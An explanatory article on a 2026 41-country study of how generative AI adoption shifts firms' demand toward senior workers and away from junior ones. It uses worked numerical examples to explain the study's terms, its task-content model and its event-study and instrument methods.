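# AI adoption and the demand for junior and senior workers: the 2026 study of 41 countries

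## What did the 41-country study find, and what do its terms mean?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. It reached a mass public with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and firms have since used it for programming, bookkeeping, correspondence and much other office work. Economists want to know how this affects labor demand, which is the number and kind of workers firms want to employ. They have focused largely on junior workers, because firms tend to give them routine work, and AI does much of that work well.

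On 21 September 2026, Bharat Chandar of Stanford University and Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London published *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, a study of which workers gain and which lose when a firm adopts generative AI. It uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. The study is a working paper, which economists circulate while they are still revising it, so the estimates may change in later versions.

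The study's main result is that junior workers' share of staff fell by 1.9 percentage points at firms that adopted generative AI, mostly because the number of senior workers grew. *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, quotes the authors describing the technology as "labor saving" for juniors and "labor expanding for seniors in exposed occupations".

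Chandar and Klein Teeselink compared the foreign affiliates of AI-adopting companies with similar control affiliates. Foreign affiliates are a company's units in countries other than its parent's. The 1.9 points are the gap in junior share that opened between the two groups, so an affiliate that kept its junior share steady could still add to the gap if the share at control affiliates was rising.

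### Junior and senior

Economists who study career stages can sort workers by job level, years of experience or age, and their findings apply to different groups depending on which measure they use.

The abstract of the 41-country paper uses "junior" and "senior" without defining them, but the accounts published alongside it suggest that the terms refer to job level. The Bloomberg report in Business Standard uses the phrases "senior positions" and "lower-level workers", and King's College London's *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally* refers to recruitment to "senior roles". These phrases describe the level of a job rather than a worker's age or years of experience, so a junior worker is probably someone in a low-level job, such as a trainee or an assistant, and a senior worker is someone in a higher-level job. It is still unclear where the line between the two falls. Counting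 an analyst three years into the job as senior rather than junior would make the starting share of junior workers smaller.

Studies in this literature often sort workers by seniority. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), who also studied whether generative AI reduces demand for junior workers in particular, used the résumés of 65 million American workers to track each firm's employment by seniority. Chandar's earlier paper with Brynjolfsson and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), used payroll records and singled out workers by age (22 to 25) rather than seniority.

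Junior workers and young workers overlap a great deal, since most people start at the bottom when they are young, but the groups are not the same. A teacher who leaves the classroom at 46 to become an entry-level data analyst is junior by job level, even though she is far older than the 22-to-25 bracket and among the most experienced people in the office by total years of work. A firm that stops hiring entry-level analysts excludes people like her as much as new graduates, but a statistic about young workers would not count them.

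Job level and experience can also change separately, so a count of senior positions alone can miss a change in who is hired into them. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied large firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for writing code. After adoption, the number of people hired into experienced software engineering positions held steady, but those hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience (roughly, years since finishing their education) and more often held a master's degree or a doctorate.

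Results about junior workers in one study and young workers in another can support each other, but their numbers are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

### Percentage points and percent

The junior share is the percentage of a firm's or affiliate's staff who are junior workers. Because the share is already a percentage, readers may confuse a percentage-point change in it with a percent change.

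Suppose an affiliate employs 1,000 people, of whom 400, or 40 percent, are junior. A fall of 1.9 percentage points lowers the junior share to 38.1 percent, or 381 juniors if the workforce stays at 1,000. A fall of 1.9 percent lowers the share by only 0.76 percentage points (1.9 percent of 40), to 39.24 percent, or about 392 juniors. The study's result is in percentage points, so reporting it as "1.9 percent" would understate the fall at this affiliate by more than half.

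The relative size of a 1.9-point drop also depends on an affiliate's initial share of junior workers. The drop reduces that share by nearly 10 percent if 20 percent of workers are junior, but by about 3 percent if 60 percent are.

There is a further trap, and it matters more for understanding the study. A share can fall although no junior worker has gone. The affiliate with 400 juniors and 600 seniors could reach a junior share of about 38.1 percent in quite different ways:

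| What the affiliate does | Juniors | Seniors | Total staff | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40.0% |
| Adds 50 seniors and keeps every junior | 400 | 650 | 1,050 | 38.1% |
| Replaces 19 juniors with 19 seniors | 381 | 619 | 1,000 | 38.1% |
| Cuts 31 juniors and adds nobody | 369 | 600 | 969 | 38.1% |

These cases differ greatly for a young person looking for a first job, but distinguishing them requires separate counts of junior and senior workers, not just the junior share. Chandar and Klein Teeselink report that the decline in the share comes primarily from growth in senior employment, so their finding is closest to the affiliate that adds 50 seniors. King's College London summarizes the study as more people being recruited to senior roles "at the expense of juniors". That wording suggests the affiliate that replaces 19 juniors with 19 seniors,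 and it is stronger than Chandar and Klein Teeselink's own summary.

Business Standard reports that senior employment rose 6.7 percent and junior employment fell 3 percent. These are percentage changes in the number of workers, not changes in a share, so subtracting one from the other does not give the 1.9 points.

### Exposure and adoption

The words "in exposed occupations" refer to AI exposure, which is how far AI could do, or help with, the tasks of an occupation, whether or not anyone uses the technology. World Bank researchers writing on eTrade for all place payroll clerks near the top of the exposure scale and roofers near the bottom. Discussions of AI and jobs often blur exposure with AI adoption, which is a firm's actual use of AI.

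An accountant at a small practice who reconciles ledgers, drafts tax letters and checks invoices is in a highly exposed occupation, because AI could do a large part of this work. But if the practice has never bought an AI tool and its partners forbid staff to use one, the firm has not adopted AI, and any change in the accountant's job next year will not be due to the firm's own use of AI. Conversely, a roofing company that uses a chatbot to write all its estimates has adopted AI, although its roofers are still among the least exposed workers in the economy.

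The gap between exposure and adoption can be wide even among programmers, whose work is among the most exposed to AI. The 5,414 firms that Raymond and Dillon studied all already managed their code on GitHub, the platform that offers Copilot, but only 62 percent had adopted Copilot by the middle of 2025, two and a half years after its launch for large firms. Between January 2022 and December 2024, the average monthly hiring rate at firms that never adopted it fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent. An economist who looked only at programmers' exposure and the fall in their hiring could easily have blamed AI for a slump that also affected firms without Copilot.

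Danish data support the same conclusion. Employment fell in industries with high exposure to AI, but Bonin and colleagues could attribute only about a quarter of the loss to firms' adoption of AI.

An exposure score also indicates what AI might change about a job, not whether the job will grow or shrink. In an earlier study of job postings in 39 countries, Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey found that two equally exposed jobs can fare entirely differently, depending on which parts of the job AI can do, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026).

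The 41-country study uses both ideas, for different purposes. Adoption sorts the firms. Chandar and Klein Teeselink infer it from job advertisements that involve the use of generative AI, on the reasoning that a firm which recruits people to work with the technology is probably using it. Exposure then sorts the occupations inside those firms. The lower junior share is a result about adoption. The claim about "exposed occupations" adds that, within adopting firms, senior employment moved toward the kinds of work that AI could do or help with. For juniors the authors are more guarded, and write only that their point estimates suggest a move away from such work. (A point estimate is the single most likely value, and it can be some distance from the truth when the margin of error is wide.)

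### Labor-saving, labor-expanding and labor-augmenting

A technology is labor-saving for a group of workers if it reduces the number of them that a firm wants to employ, and labor-expanding if it raises that number. Because each term applies to one type of worker at a time, the same technology can be labor-saving for juniors and labor-expanding for seniors.

Firms can save labor without layoffs. A firm that wants fewer juniors can wait for some to leave or be promoted, and then not replace them. The firms in Raymond and Dillon's study did roughly this. After adopting Copilot, they hired fewer technical workers, while the rate at which technical workers left did not change meaningfully.

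The result for seniors is about demand for them, which is different from whether AI augments them. A technology is labor-augmenting if it makes each worker count for more in production. Economists often write this as a product, *A* × *L*, where *L* is the number of workers and *A* is how much each one contributes. Augmentation raises *A*, but the firm may then want either a larger or a smaller *L*.

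Imagine an audit firm with ten senior auditors, each of whom can review 20 clients' accounts a year, for a total of 200. An AI tool then lets each auditor review 25. The tool is labor-augmenting because each auditor gets through a quarter more work. If the firm still has 200 clients, it needs only eight auditors, and the tool is labor-saving. If lower fees increase the number of clients to 300, the firm needs twelve auditors, and the tool is labor-expanding. At 250 clients, it still needs ten. *A* rises by the same amount in all three cases, and the number of auditors needed differs because the amount of new work differs.

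Higher productivity does not always mean more jobs. Raymond and Dillon explain that productivity gains on existing tasks reduce the labor a firm needs for a given level of output, while expanding output increases the labor it needs. Hosseini and Lichtinger likewise refer to "labor-saving productivity gains". Junior programmers may be the clearest example. Experiments have found that novices get the largest productivity gains from generative AI on individual tasks, which suggests that it augments them most. Yet the firms that adopted Copilot cut back on hiring junior software engineers and kept hiring experienced ones at about the same rate.

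The terms are easy to confuse, even in research. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms that replace paid labor with AI, allows for the possibility that "AI is labor-augmenting, and aggregate labor demand increases". Both claims may be true, but labor-augmenting AI does not necessarily increase aggregate labor demand.

Augmentation could well be part of why adopting firms employ more senior workers, but a larger number of seniors does not by itself show that each became more productive. A firm might need more senior staff to check what the AI produces, even if checking left each of them less time for other work.

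## How can one technology lower demand for some workers and raise it for others?

An insurance company that adopts generative AI may want more staff overall, because it can handle claims more cheaply and win more customers. It may also use the software for part of its clerks' work and give its experienced claims adjusters more to do. The number of clerks can then fall even as total staff grows, if they lose enough of their work, and the number of adjusters can grow faster than total staff.

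Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* splits the change in demand for each type of worker after a firm adopts AI into a productivity effect and a change in task content. The productivity effect is the change in demand for all of the firm's workers because the firm has become more productive. Task content is the set of tasks the firm assigns to a given type of worker, and it can grow for one type while it shrinks for another.

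In simplified form, for a type of worker *g* (juniors, say, or seniors):

change in log employment of *g* = common effect + task-content effect of *g*

The productivity effect is the same for every type of worker. Because the formula uses logarithms, the two effects add rather than multiply. For small changes, the change in the log is close to the percentage change, so the examples below use ordinary percentages. The formula does not show wages and prices explicitly, and it combines all changes to a group's tasks into a single number.

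Business Standard reported that senior employment rose 6.7 percent and junior employment fell 3 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the common effect of growth raised employment in both groups by 2 percent. The task-content effect would then be the remainder, −5 percentage points for juniors and +4.7 for seniors.

At an affiliate with 400 juniors and 600 seniors, growth alone would have raised employment to 408 juniors and 612 seniors. The affiliate ends up with 388 juniors and about 640 seniors instead, so the change in tasks accounts for 20 fewer juniors and about 28 more seniors.

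In the model, a firm's growth adds juniors and seniors at the same rate, so any senior growth beyond that rate must come from tasks moving toward seniors. The 3 percent fall for juniors understates how much work they lost, because the firm's growth offset part of the loss.

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

The idea of task content comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which sets out a general framework for how technology affects labor demand. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either labor or capital (machines and software). A new technology can then affect labor demand in three ways, all of which the insurer's claims department can illustrate.

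A displacement effect occurs when capital takes over tasks that people used to do. Suppose clerks in a department spend part of each day reading claimants' letters and typing the details into a database. If an AI system starts doing this, the department needs fewer hours of clerical work for each claim.

But each claim now also costs less to process, which can increase the need for workers through the productivity effect. If the insurer passes some of the saving on as lower premiums, it sells more policies and receives more claims. It then needs more people for the work the software does not do, such as interviewing witnesses and negotiating with repair shops.

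Lastly, the technology can create new tasks. For example, people have to check the AI's summaries against the original letters and deal with customers who dispute an automatic refusal. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting gain for workers a reinstatement effect. It arises when labor has a comparative advantage in the new tasks, meaning that people are better at them, relative to machines, than at other tasks.

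The productivity effect may be too small to make up for displacement. If typing took up 30 percent of the department's working hours, each claim now takes 30 percent fewer hours, and the department needs about 43 percent more claims to keep everyone busy (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Whether that many arrive depends on how far premiums fall and how customers respond. If the software costs almost as much as the clerks did, premiums will hardly fall, and the department will lose clerks without gaining much business.

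Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation may reduce labor demand even as it raises productivity. It always reduces labor's share of value added, which is the part of the value a business creates that it pays to its workers. New tasks always raise both that share and labor demand. Using US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

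Their framework divides tasks between labor and capital. Chandar and Klein Teeselink track task content separately for each type of worker, which matters because a task can also pass from one type of worker to another. Suppose a clerk used to draft the insurer's refusal letters, and an adjuster now produces them with AI in two minutes. The task still belongs to labor, so a count that only separates people from machines would miss the change. A count by type of worker would show a loss for juniors and a gain for seniors.

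Tasks could also move the other way. A clerk might settle claims that used to require an adjuster, with an AI system to explain the policy terms. The framework allows for either, so only data can show which is happening.

There is some direct evidence that junior workers' tasks are changing. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger found that AI-exposed tasks are increasingly disappearing from junior job postings, even within the same occupation. Raymond and Dillon found that the slowdown in hiring after firms adopted Copilot was concentrated in the junior technical roles that involve the most coding. A purely firm-wide effect would have slowed hiring in other roles too.

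Both findings fit an argument in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) that junior workers may be vulnerable because of the tasks they perform, not because they are junior. If so, juniors who do more complex work should face less risk of replacement.

A firm can change the tasks its workers do by hiring for different jobs or by rewriting the jobs it already has. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses job postings to separate shifts in the mix of advertised jobs from changes in the tasks of comparable jobs. An insurer that stops advertising for data-entry clerks and starts advertising for fraud investigators has changed its mix of jobs. If it still advertises for claims clerks but drops typing from their duties, it has changed the content of a job. A count of employees by job title would show the new investigators but not the change in the clerks' duties.

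Displacement is also likely to be partial in most workplaces. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey which found that workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but that in most of these fewer than half of workers use it. One clerk may still type in every letter by hand while a colleague in the same office uses AI to do it.

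### Telling the two effects apart

The example above assumed a common effect of 2 percent. Without such an assumption, the employment figures cannot separate the two effects. They supply two numbers, one for juniors and one for seniors, while the formula has three unknowns: the common effect and a task-content effect for each group. Different assumptions about the common effect give quite different accounts of the same data:

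| Assumed common effect | Task-content effect, juniors | Task-content effect, seniors | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.0 | +6.7 | 9.7 |
| +2% | −5.0 | +4.7 | 9.7 |
| +6.7% | −9.7 | 0 | 9.7 |

The gap between seniors and juniors is 9.7 points whatever the size of the common effect, because that effect raises demand for both groups equally. Within the model, then, tasks moved toward seniors relative to juniors. It is harder to tell whether seniors gained tasks in absolute terms, because that depends on the size of the common effect. If it was 6.7 percent, seniors gained no tasks, and all the extra senior jobs came from growth.

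Economists can estimate the common effect in several ways, each with its own assumption. They can measure the growth in a firm's sales or output and work out how many workers of each type that growth would have required. They can also track employment among workers whose tasks AI barely affects. If the number of cleaners and drivers at the insurer grew by 2 percent relative to similar firms, then 2 percent is a reasonable estimate of the common effect, provided the insurer did not change how much of this work it contracts out.

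Another approach is to assume that every task juniors lose goes to seniors, so that the task-content effects cancel out across the workforce. At the affiliate with 400 juniors and 600 seniors, the common effect would then equal the growth in total staff, about 2.8 percent. But this assumption rules out displacement by software and the creation of new tasks, the main things Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework is meant to capture.

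Chandar and Klein Teeselink use their model to estimate productivity gains from data on vacancies and workers rather than sales. They describe the result as only "suggestive evidence of modest productivity gains". The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened to employment if tasks had not moved. Still, if the gains are modest, a common effect as large as 6.7 percent is unlikely unless customers respond very strongly to small savings. This makes it more likely that seniors gained tasks.

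The simplified formula assumes that growth raises demand for every type of worker at the same rate, which is especially doubtful. An insurer with twice as many customers may need twice as many clerks, but it does not need two finance directors. A company that opens a new office may send experienced people first and hire trainees a year later. The formula would count either pattern as a change in task content, although no task had moved. It would do the same with a change in relative pay, which may lead a firm to hire fewer juniors because they have become more expensive. The task-content effect therefore includes everything that affects one type of worker and not the others.

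Research on other firms suggests that the common effect can vary widely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that AI strongly substituted for labor in individual tasks but had only modest effects on total employment. Demand fell in exposed occupations, but higher productivity at AI-adopting firms raised labor demand enough to offset the loss.

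In software development, the productivity effect seems weaker than the gains on individual tasks would suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied the adoption of AI coding tools using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including coding activity and calendar entries. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output or employment. With AI agents, which can carry out longer pieces of work on their own, the bottleneck on software output was how fast people could review the code. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

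### When higher productivity adds jobs

The audit firm in the earlier example needed eight, ten or twelve auditors after the same rise in *A* (the contribution of each worker), depending on how many clients it had. Economists express this dependence with an elasticity, which measures how strongly one quantity responds to another.

Call *A* × *L* "effective labor", the total amount of work that a group of workers gets through. If each worker costs a wage *w*, a unit of effective labor costs *w*/*A*, so a rise in *A* makes it cheaper. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand for effective labor: when its cost falls by 1 percent, the firm wants about *e* percent more of it. If wages stay the same, the amount of effective labor that the firm wants is proportional to *A*^*e*. Dividing by *A* gives the number of workers:

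*L* is proportional to *A*^(*e* − 1)

Employment therefore rises with productivity if *e* is greater than 1, falls if *e* is less than 1, and does not change if *e* equals 1. Suppose AI raises *A* by 10 percent. With *e* = 0.5, the firm wants 4.9 percent more effective labor, but each worker now supplies 10 percent more, so the number of workers falls by about 4.7 percent. With *e* = 1.5, the firm wants 15.4 percent more effective labor, so the number of workers rises by about 4.9 percent.

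Some firms expand a lot after adopting AI. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied small merchants on a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into its merchants' software. Adoption raised the number of orders by 47 percent and reduced staff time per order. With that many more orders, total staff time would fall only if time per order dropped by more than about 32 percent. But the AI system also helped merchants reach customers and describe their products better, so the rise in orders is not simply a response to cheaper labor and does not give a value for *e*.

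The elasticity depends partly on how customers respond to lower prices and partly on how large a share of the firm's costs goes to the workers in question. A standard textbook formula combines these:

*e* = *s* × *η* + (1 − *s*) × *σ*

Here *s* is the group's share of the firm's costs, *η* (eta) is how strongly customers respond to the product's price, and *σ* (sigma) is how easily the firm can use this group's work in place of other inputs. If a group accounts for nearly all costs, *η* matters most. If it accounts for a small part, *σ* matters more, because making the group more productive barely lowers the product's price.

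AI can reduce demand for juniors by making them more productive, while raising demand for seniors. For example, juniors might account for 20 percent of a consultancy's costs and seniors for the rest. Its clients respond fairly strongly to price (*η* = 1.8), but junior work is a poor replacement for senior work (*σ* = 0.3), since more background research can do little to replace a partner's advice. For juniors, *e* is then 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.6. If AI makes juniors 10 percent more productive and seniors no more productive, the consultancy will want about 4 percent fewer juniors. It will also want about 3 percent more seniors, because lower fees bring in more projects and every project needs senior advice.

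*Will AI Replace Juniors?* calls the outcome for juniors in this example a productivity paradox. That outcome is a realistic possibility, since novices often gain the most from generative AI.

The effect on employment also seems to depend on whether AI needs people to work with it. *AI, Output, and Employment*, by Johnston and Makridis, compares US industries and states with different levels of AI exposure, using administrative data on nearly all employers. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure (a typical difference between high and average exposure) raised output by 7 percent. It also raised employment by 4 percent where AI probably requires human collaboration, but had no significant effect on employment where AI can perform tasks independently.

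The consultancy example also makes the 41-country study harder to interpret. The firm employed more senior staff and fewer juniors, although no tasks moved between them and no new tasks appeared. The simplified formula would still give a negative task-content effect for juniors, because their employment fell while the firm grew. So a gap like the 9.7 points above could partly reflect AI making juniors more productive at the tasks they already had.

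## How did the study measure AI adoption and isolate its effect?

To apply the model in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink needed to know which firms use generative AI and when they started, how many juniors and seniors they employ, and how those numbers would have changed without AI. Such information has been scarce, and in *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) had listed the need for better data on firms' AI use and for evidence from other countries among the gaps in the research.

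### Job postings and employment records

The study's job postings and employment records cover January 2021 to March 2026, according to Business Standard. The postings show what kinds of workers firms are looking for and whether the work involves generative AI. Counting junior and senior workers requires the employment records, because a firm may never fill a job it advertises, or may hire twenty people through one advertisement.

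The data start almost two years before the release of ChatGPT and end more than three years after it. Business Standard describes the changes in employment as "over five years", which is the length of the data rather than the time firms had been using AI. A company that adopted AI in mid-2024 had used it for less than two years by the end of the data.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink do not name their data providers in the paper's abstract. Large collections of job postings usually come from companies that gather them from the web. For example, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) uses US data from Lightcast, which collects listings from company career pages, job boards and aggregator sites. Payroll and tax records are rarely shared outside the country that collected them, so researchers studying employment in dozens of countries often use online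 résumés and professional profiles, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did for the United States.

Both kinds of data have gaps. Online postings omit jobs that firms fill by word of mouth, through headhunters or by promoting existing staff. Online profiles are most common among office workers with degrees, so they provide little data on cleaners, builders or farm workers. Coverage is also likely to be thin in countries where many people work without a formal contract or few people use these websites.

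Some of these gaps matter little here. If the records miss a third of the clerks at both adopting companies and other companies, a comparison between the two can still be about right. Delays could be more of a problem, because a graduate may wait months before adding a first job to an online profile, so the latest data would undercount new juniors. If adopting companies had recently started to hire more juniors than other companies, the records would miss part of that increase.

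### Inferring adoption from job advertisements

The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* does not give the exact rule for inferring adoption from job advertisements, but researchers generally build this kind of measure in three steps. First, they match each advertisement to an employer, and each employer to the company that owns it. They then sort the advertisements by whether the job involves generative AI, which requires software when there are a billion postings. Finally, they set an adoption date, such as the month of a company's first relevant advertisement or the month when such advertisements pass a certain share of the total.

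Sorting the advertisements is difficult because one can mention AI even if the job doesn't involve generative AI. If an insurer wants a claims analyst to summarize claimants' letters with a generative AI assistant and correct its mistakes, that advertisement should count. An advertisement for a statistician to build a model that predicts fraud should not count, because that kind of AI produces a risk score rather than text or images. Nor should an advertisement for a receptionist that tells applicants not to write their cover letters with ChatGPT, although a simple search for "ChatGPT" would pick it up.

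Hosseini and Lichtinger use a narrower measure: they look for "GenAI integrator" postings, which suggest that a firm is actively implementing the technology. The claims analyst would use AI without integrating it into anything, and so might count under the broader measure but not under this one.

Many firms use AI without mentioning it in job advertisements. For example, a firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its existing staff has no need to advertise that. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI.

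Employers may not know about some of their employees' AI use. *German staff are bringing AI into work before employers formalise its use* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a University of Konstanz survey of 1,105 employed people, 38 percent of whom used AI at work. Only 55 percent of those users said their employer had officially introduced the tool they used most.

Companies like these end up in the control group, which makes the effect of AI look smaller in a simple comparison. Suppose that 90 percent of the companies classed as adopters use AI, but so do 30 percent of the controls. If using AI lowers a company's junior share by 3 percentage points, the average falls by 2.7 points among the adopters and 0.9 points among the controls, so the comparison shows a gap of 1.8 points instead of 3.

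The opposite error is to class a firm as an adopter when it hardly uses AI. A firm may ask for experience with generative AI because its competitors do, or advertise for a project it later drops. Even regular use can be light. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly used AI, but executives' use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

AI's effect on employment seems to depend on how much a firm uses it. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) measured adoption by how much 21,559 American firms spent on AI through Ramp, a payments company that employs two of the paper's three authors. Firms that spent the most increased employment by roughly 10 percent after adoption, while light spenders saw no statistically significant change. A measure that counts a single advertisement the same as a company-wide rollout would average the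 two groups together.

The adoption dates can also be wrong. If a company's staff started using AI a year before its first relevant advertisement, some of the effect on employment will appear to come before adoption.

### Does the measure favor firms that are hiring?

Job advertisements can identify a firm as an AI adopter only if the firm is recruiting. Suppose that at every firm that uses AI, one advertisement in 200 mentions it. A firm that posts 20 advertisements a year would have about a 10 percent chance of being detected that year, while a firm that posts 400 would have about an 87 percent chance. Growing firms would therefore be much easier to detect than shrinking firms that use AI just as heavily, so the firms classed as adopters would tend to be adding staff regardless of AI's effect on employment.

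A similar problem could affect the junior share. Firms may want experienced people to introduce a new technology, so advertisements that mention generative AI may often be for senior jobs. The same recruitment would then both identify the firm as an adopter and add to its senior staff.

Hiring senior AI specialists probably cannot explain the whole result. At an affiliate with 400 juniors and 600 seniors, hiring ten of them lowers the junior share from 40 to 39.6 percent. Lowering it by 1.9 points would take about 50 specialists, or one for every 20 existing employees, which is a lot for an insurer or a retailer. But a company that recruits AI specialists may also be looking for experienced staff in other departments, for reasons unrelated to AI.

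Studying foreign affiliates may reduce the problem. If a German insurer is classified as an adopter from its job advertisements in Germany, and the study measures the junior share at its Brazilian affiliate, those advertisements do not directly produce the hires being counted. This advantage is lost if the affiliate's own advertisements are also used to classify the company.

Researchers could check for this bias by leaving AI specialists out of the employment counts, or by using only advertisements for ordinary jobs, like the claims analyst's, to classify companies. Chandar and Klein Teeselink report neither check in their abstract, so the bias remains a serious concern, especially for the finding that senior employment grew.

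### Why a plain comparison misleads

Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, even a perfect list of adopters would not show how AI affects employment. Raymond and Dillon found that before GitHub Copilot came out, early adopters of AI had been hiring more workers than other firms and had larger, more technical and older workforces. Firms with older workforces probably have fewer juniors, so comparing adopters' staff with other firms' after the launch could make it look as if Copilot had reduced the number of juniors, even if it had no effect.

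Bonin and colleagues faced the same difficulty in Denmark, where adopters are larger than other firms and employ more people in AI-exposed occupations. They therefore compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend and tested whether adopters fell further below trend than non-adopters did.

Comparing a firm with its own past removes the influence of lasting differences between firms, such as industry or a long-standing preference for experienced staff, but not of changes that coincide with AI adoption. For example, a new chief executive might buy AI tools and replace a graduate training scheme with experienced recruits in the same year, and neither decision would be predictable from the firm's past.

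### The event study

An event study compares affected and unaffected units, period by period, before and after an event. Chandar and Klein Teeselink compare foreign affiliates of AI-adopting companies with control affiliates, but they do not explain in the abstract how they chose the controls. Ideally, a treated affiliate and its control would be in the same country and industry and of similar size. For example, if a German insurer adopted AI, its São Paulo affiliate could be compared with the São Paulo affiliate of an Italian insurer that had not. A rise in Brazilian interest rates would affect both affiliates, so it would be less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI.

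For each period, the estimate is the difference between two changes:

effect = change in junior share at treated affiliates − change in junior share at control affiliates

Both changes start from the last period before adoption. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Time from adoption | Treated affiliates | Control affiliates | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 41.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |
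| Last quarter before | 40.6% | 38.6% | 0.0 (starting point) |
| One year after | 39.4% | 38.2% | −0.8 |
| Two years after | 38.1% | 38.0% | −1.9 |

Between the last quarter before adoption and two years after it, the junior share fell by 2.5 points at the treated affiliates and by 0.6 points at the controls. The event study subtracts the decline common to both groups and attributes the remaining 1.9 points to adoption. Comparing the two groups only at the two-year mark would suggest that AI had no effect, because their junior shares were almost the same by then.

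The rows before adoption show whether the two groups were already on different trends. If the junior share had been falling faster at treated affiliates than at the controls, the later gap could be a continuation of that difference. In the table, the junior share fell by 0.4 points in both groups before adoption, so there is no sign of this problem. The study's data go back far enough for such a test, but the abstract does not report the trends before adoption. Even if the trends were parallel, the later gap could still come from a change that arrived together with AI, like the new chief executive's hiring policy.

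Because companies adopt AI at different times, not every affiliate is a suitable control. An affiliate whose parent adopted in 2023 is a poor control for one whose parent adopted in 2025, since AI may still be lowering the earlier adopter's junior share. Comparing the two would then hide part of the effect.

The precision of the estimate also depends more on the number of adopting companies than on the number of postings or employees. A company with affiliates in 20 countries provides 20 comparisons, but it may have made only one decision to adopt AI. Any other change at the company that year could also affect all 20 affiliates.

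### What the instrument has to do

Studying foreign affiliates rules out some alternative explanations. If a German insurer buys AI tools because business is booming in Germany, it did not base that decision on its staffing in Brazil. But a boom across the whole company could lead it both to adopt AI and to hire experienced people everywhere. Researchers can address this problem with an instrument, a source of variation in adoption that should affect employment only through adoption.

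Chandar and Klein Teeselink call their event study "instrumented" but don't name the instrument in the abstract. Their result's credibility depends a great deal on the choice of instrument. Raymond and Dillon, for example, used firms' software procurement cycles, the schedules on which firms review what software they buy. Firms had set these schedules in advance, so a review could fall soon after Copilot's launch for reasons unrelated to the firm's hiring plans.

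Suppose, purely as an illustration, that half of a group of multinationals have a software review soon after an AI tool comes out, and that the other half have theirs much later. By the end of the year, 60 percent of the early-review companies have adopted the tool, compared with 40 percent of the others. The junior share at their foreign affiliates has fallen by 0.38 points more in the early-review group. If the timing of the review affected staffing only through adoption, the 20 percent of companies whose decision it changed must account for the whole difference:

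effect = 0.38 ÷ 0.20 = 1.9 percentage points

The result applies only to that 20 percent, because companies that would have adopted or refused the tool in any case make up the same share of both groups and cancel out. Raymond and Dillon therefore specify that Copilot reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29 percent "among review-induced adopters". The effect may be different at firms that rushed to buy it.

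If the measure of adoption misses some users, the effect looks too small in a simple comparison but can look too large in an instrumented one. Suppose that job advertisements reveal only three quarters of the adopters in each group. Measured adoption would then be 45 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other, a difference of 15 points instead of 20. The difference in junior share would still be 0.38 points, so the estimate would rise to about 2.5 points. If the advertisements Chandar and Klein Teeselink used missed a quarter of adopters in this way, a true effect of about 1.4 points would produce their estimate of 1.9.

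Researchers can check whether an instrument changes adoption, but they cannot fully test whether it affects employment in some other way. For example, a software review might also lead a firm to replace its accounting system, so that it needs fewer bookkeepers. The procurement cycle would then have affected employment through something other than Copilot.

### Reorganization by the parent company

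A multinational that adopts AI may also reorganize its operations worldwide. It might close its affiliates' back offices and move their clerical work to one center in Poland, or move senior posts from headquarters to the affiliates. Either change would lower the junior share at affiliates outside Poland, even if nobody there used AI.

Moving senior posts abroad would produce a pattern very close to the one the study found. If a German insurer moves 50 senior posts to a foreign affiliate with 400 juniors and 600 seniors, the junior share there falls by 1.9 points solely because the number of seniors grew, even though the company as a whole has no more senior staff.

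An instrument would remove the effect of reorganizations that only coincide with AI adoption, because these should be equally common whether the instrument pushed a company toward adoption or away from it. It would not remove the effect of reorganizations that adoption causes. If buying AI leads the insurer to move its senior posts, anything that leads it to buy AI, including the instrument, will also lead it to move the posts.

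Reorganization seems to be a common part of adoption. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use its AI model Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. It would be odd to exclude all such changes from the effect of AI. If the insurer has its adjusters write the letters that clerks used to draft, because AI has made drafting quick, that is the kind of change the study is meant to measure. Moving an adjuster's post from Munich to São Paulo is different, because one country gains a job that another loses.

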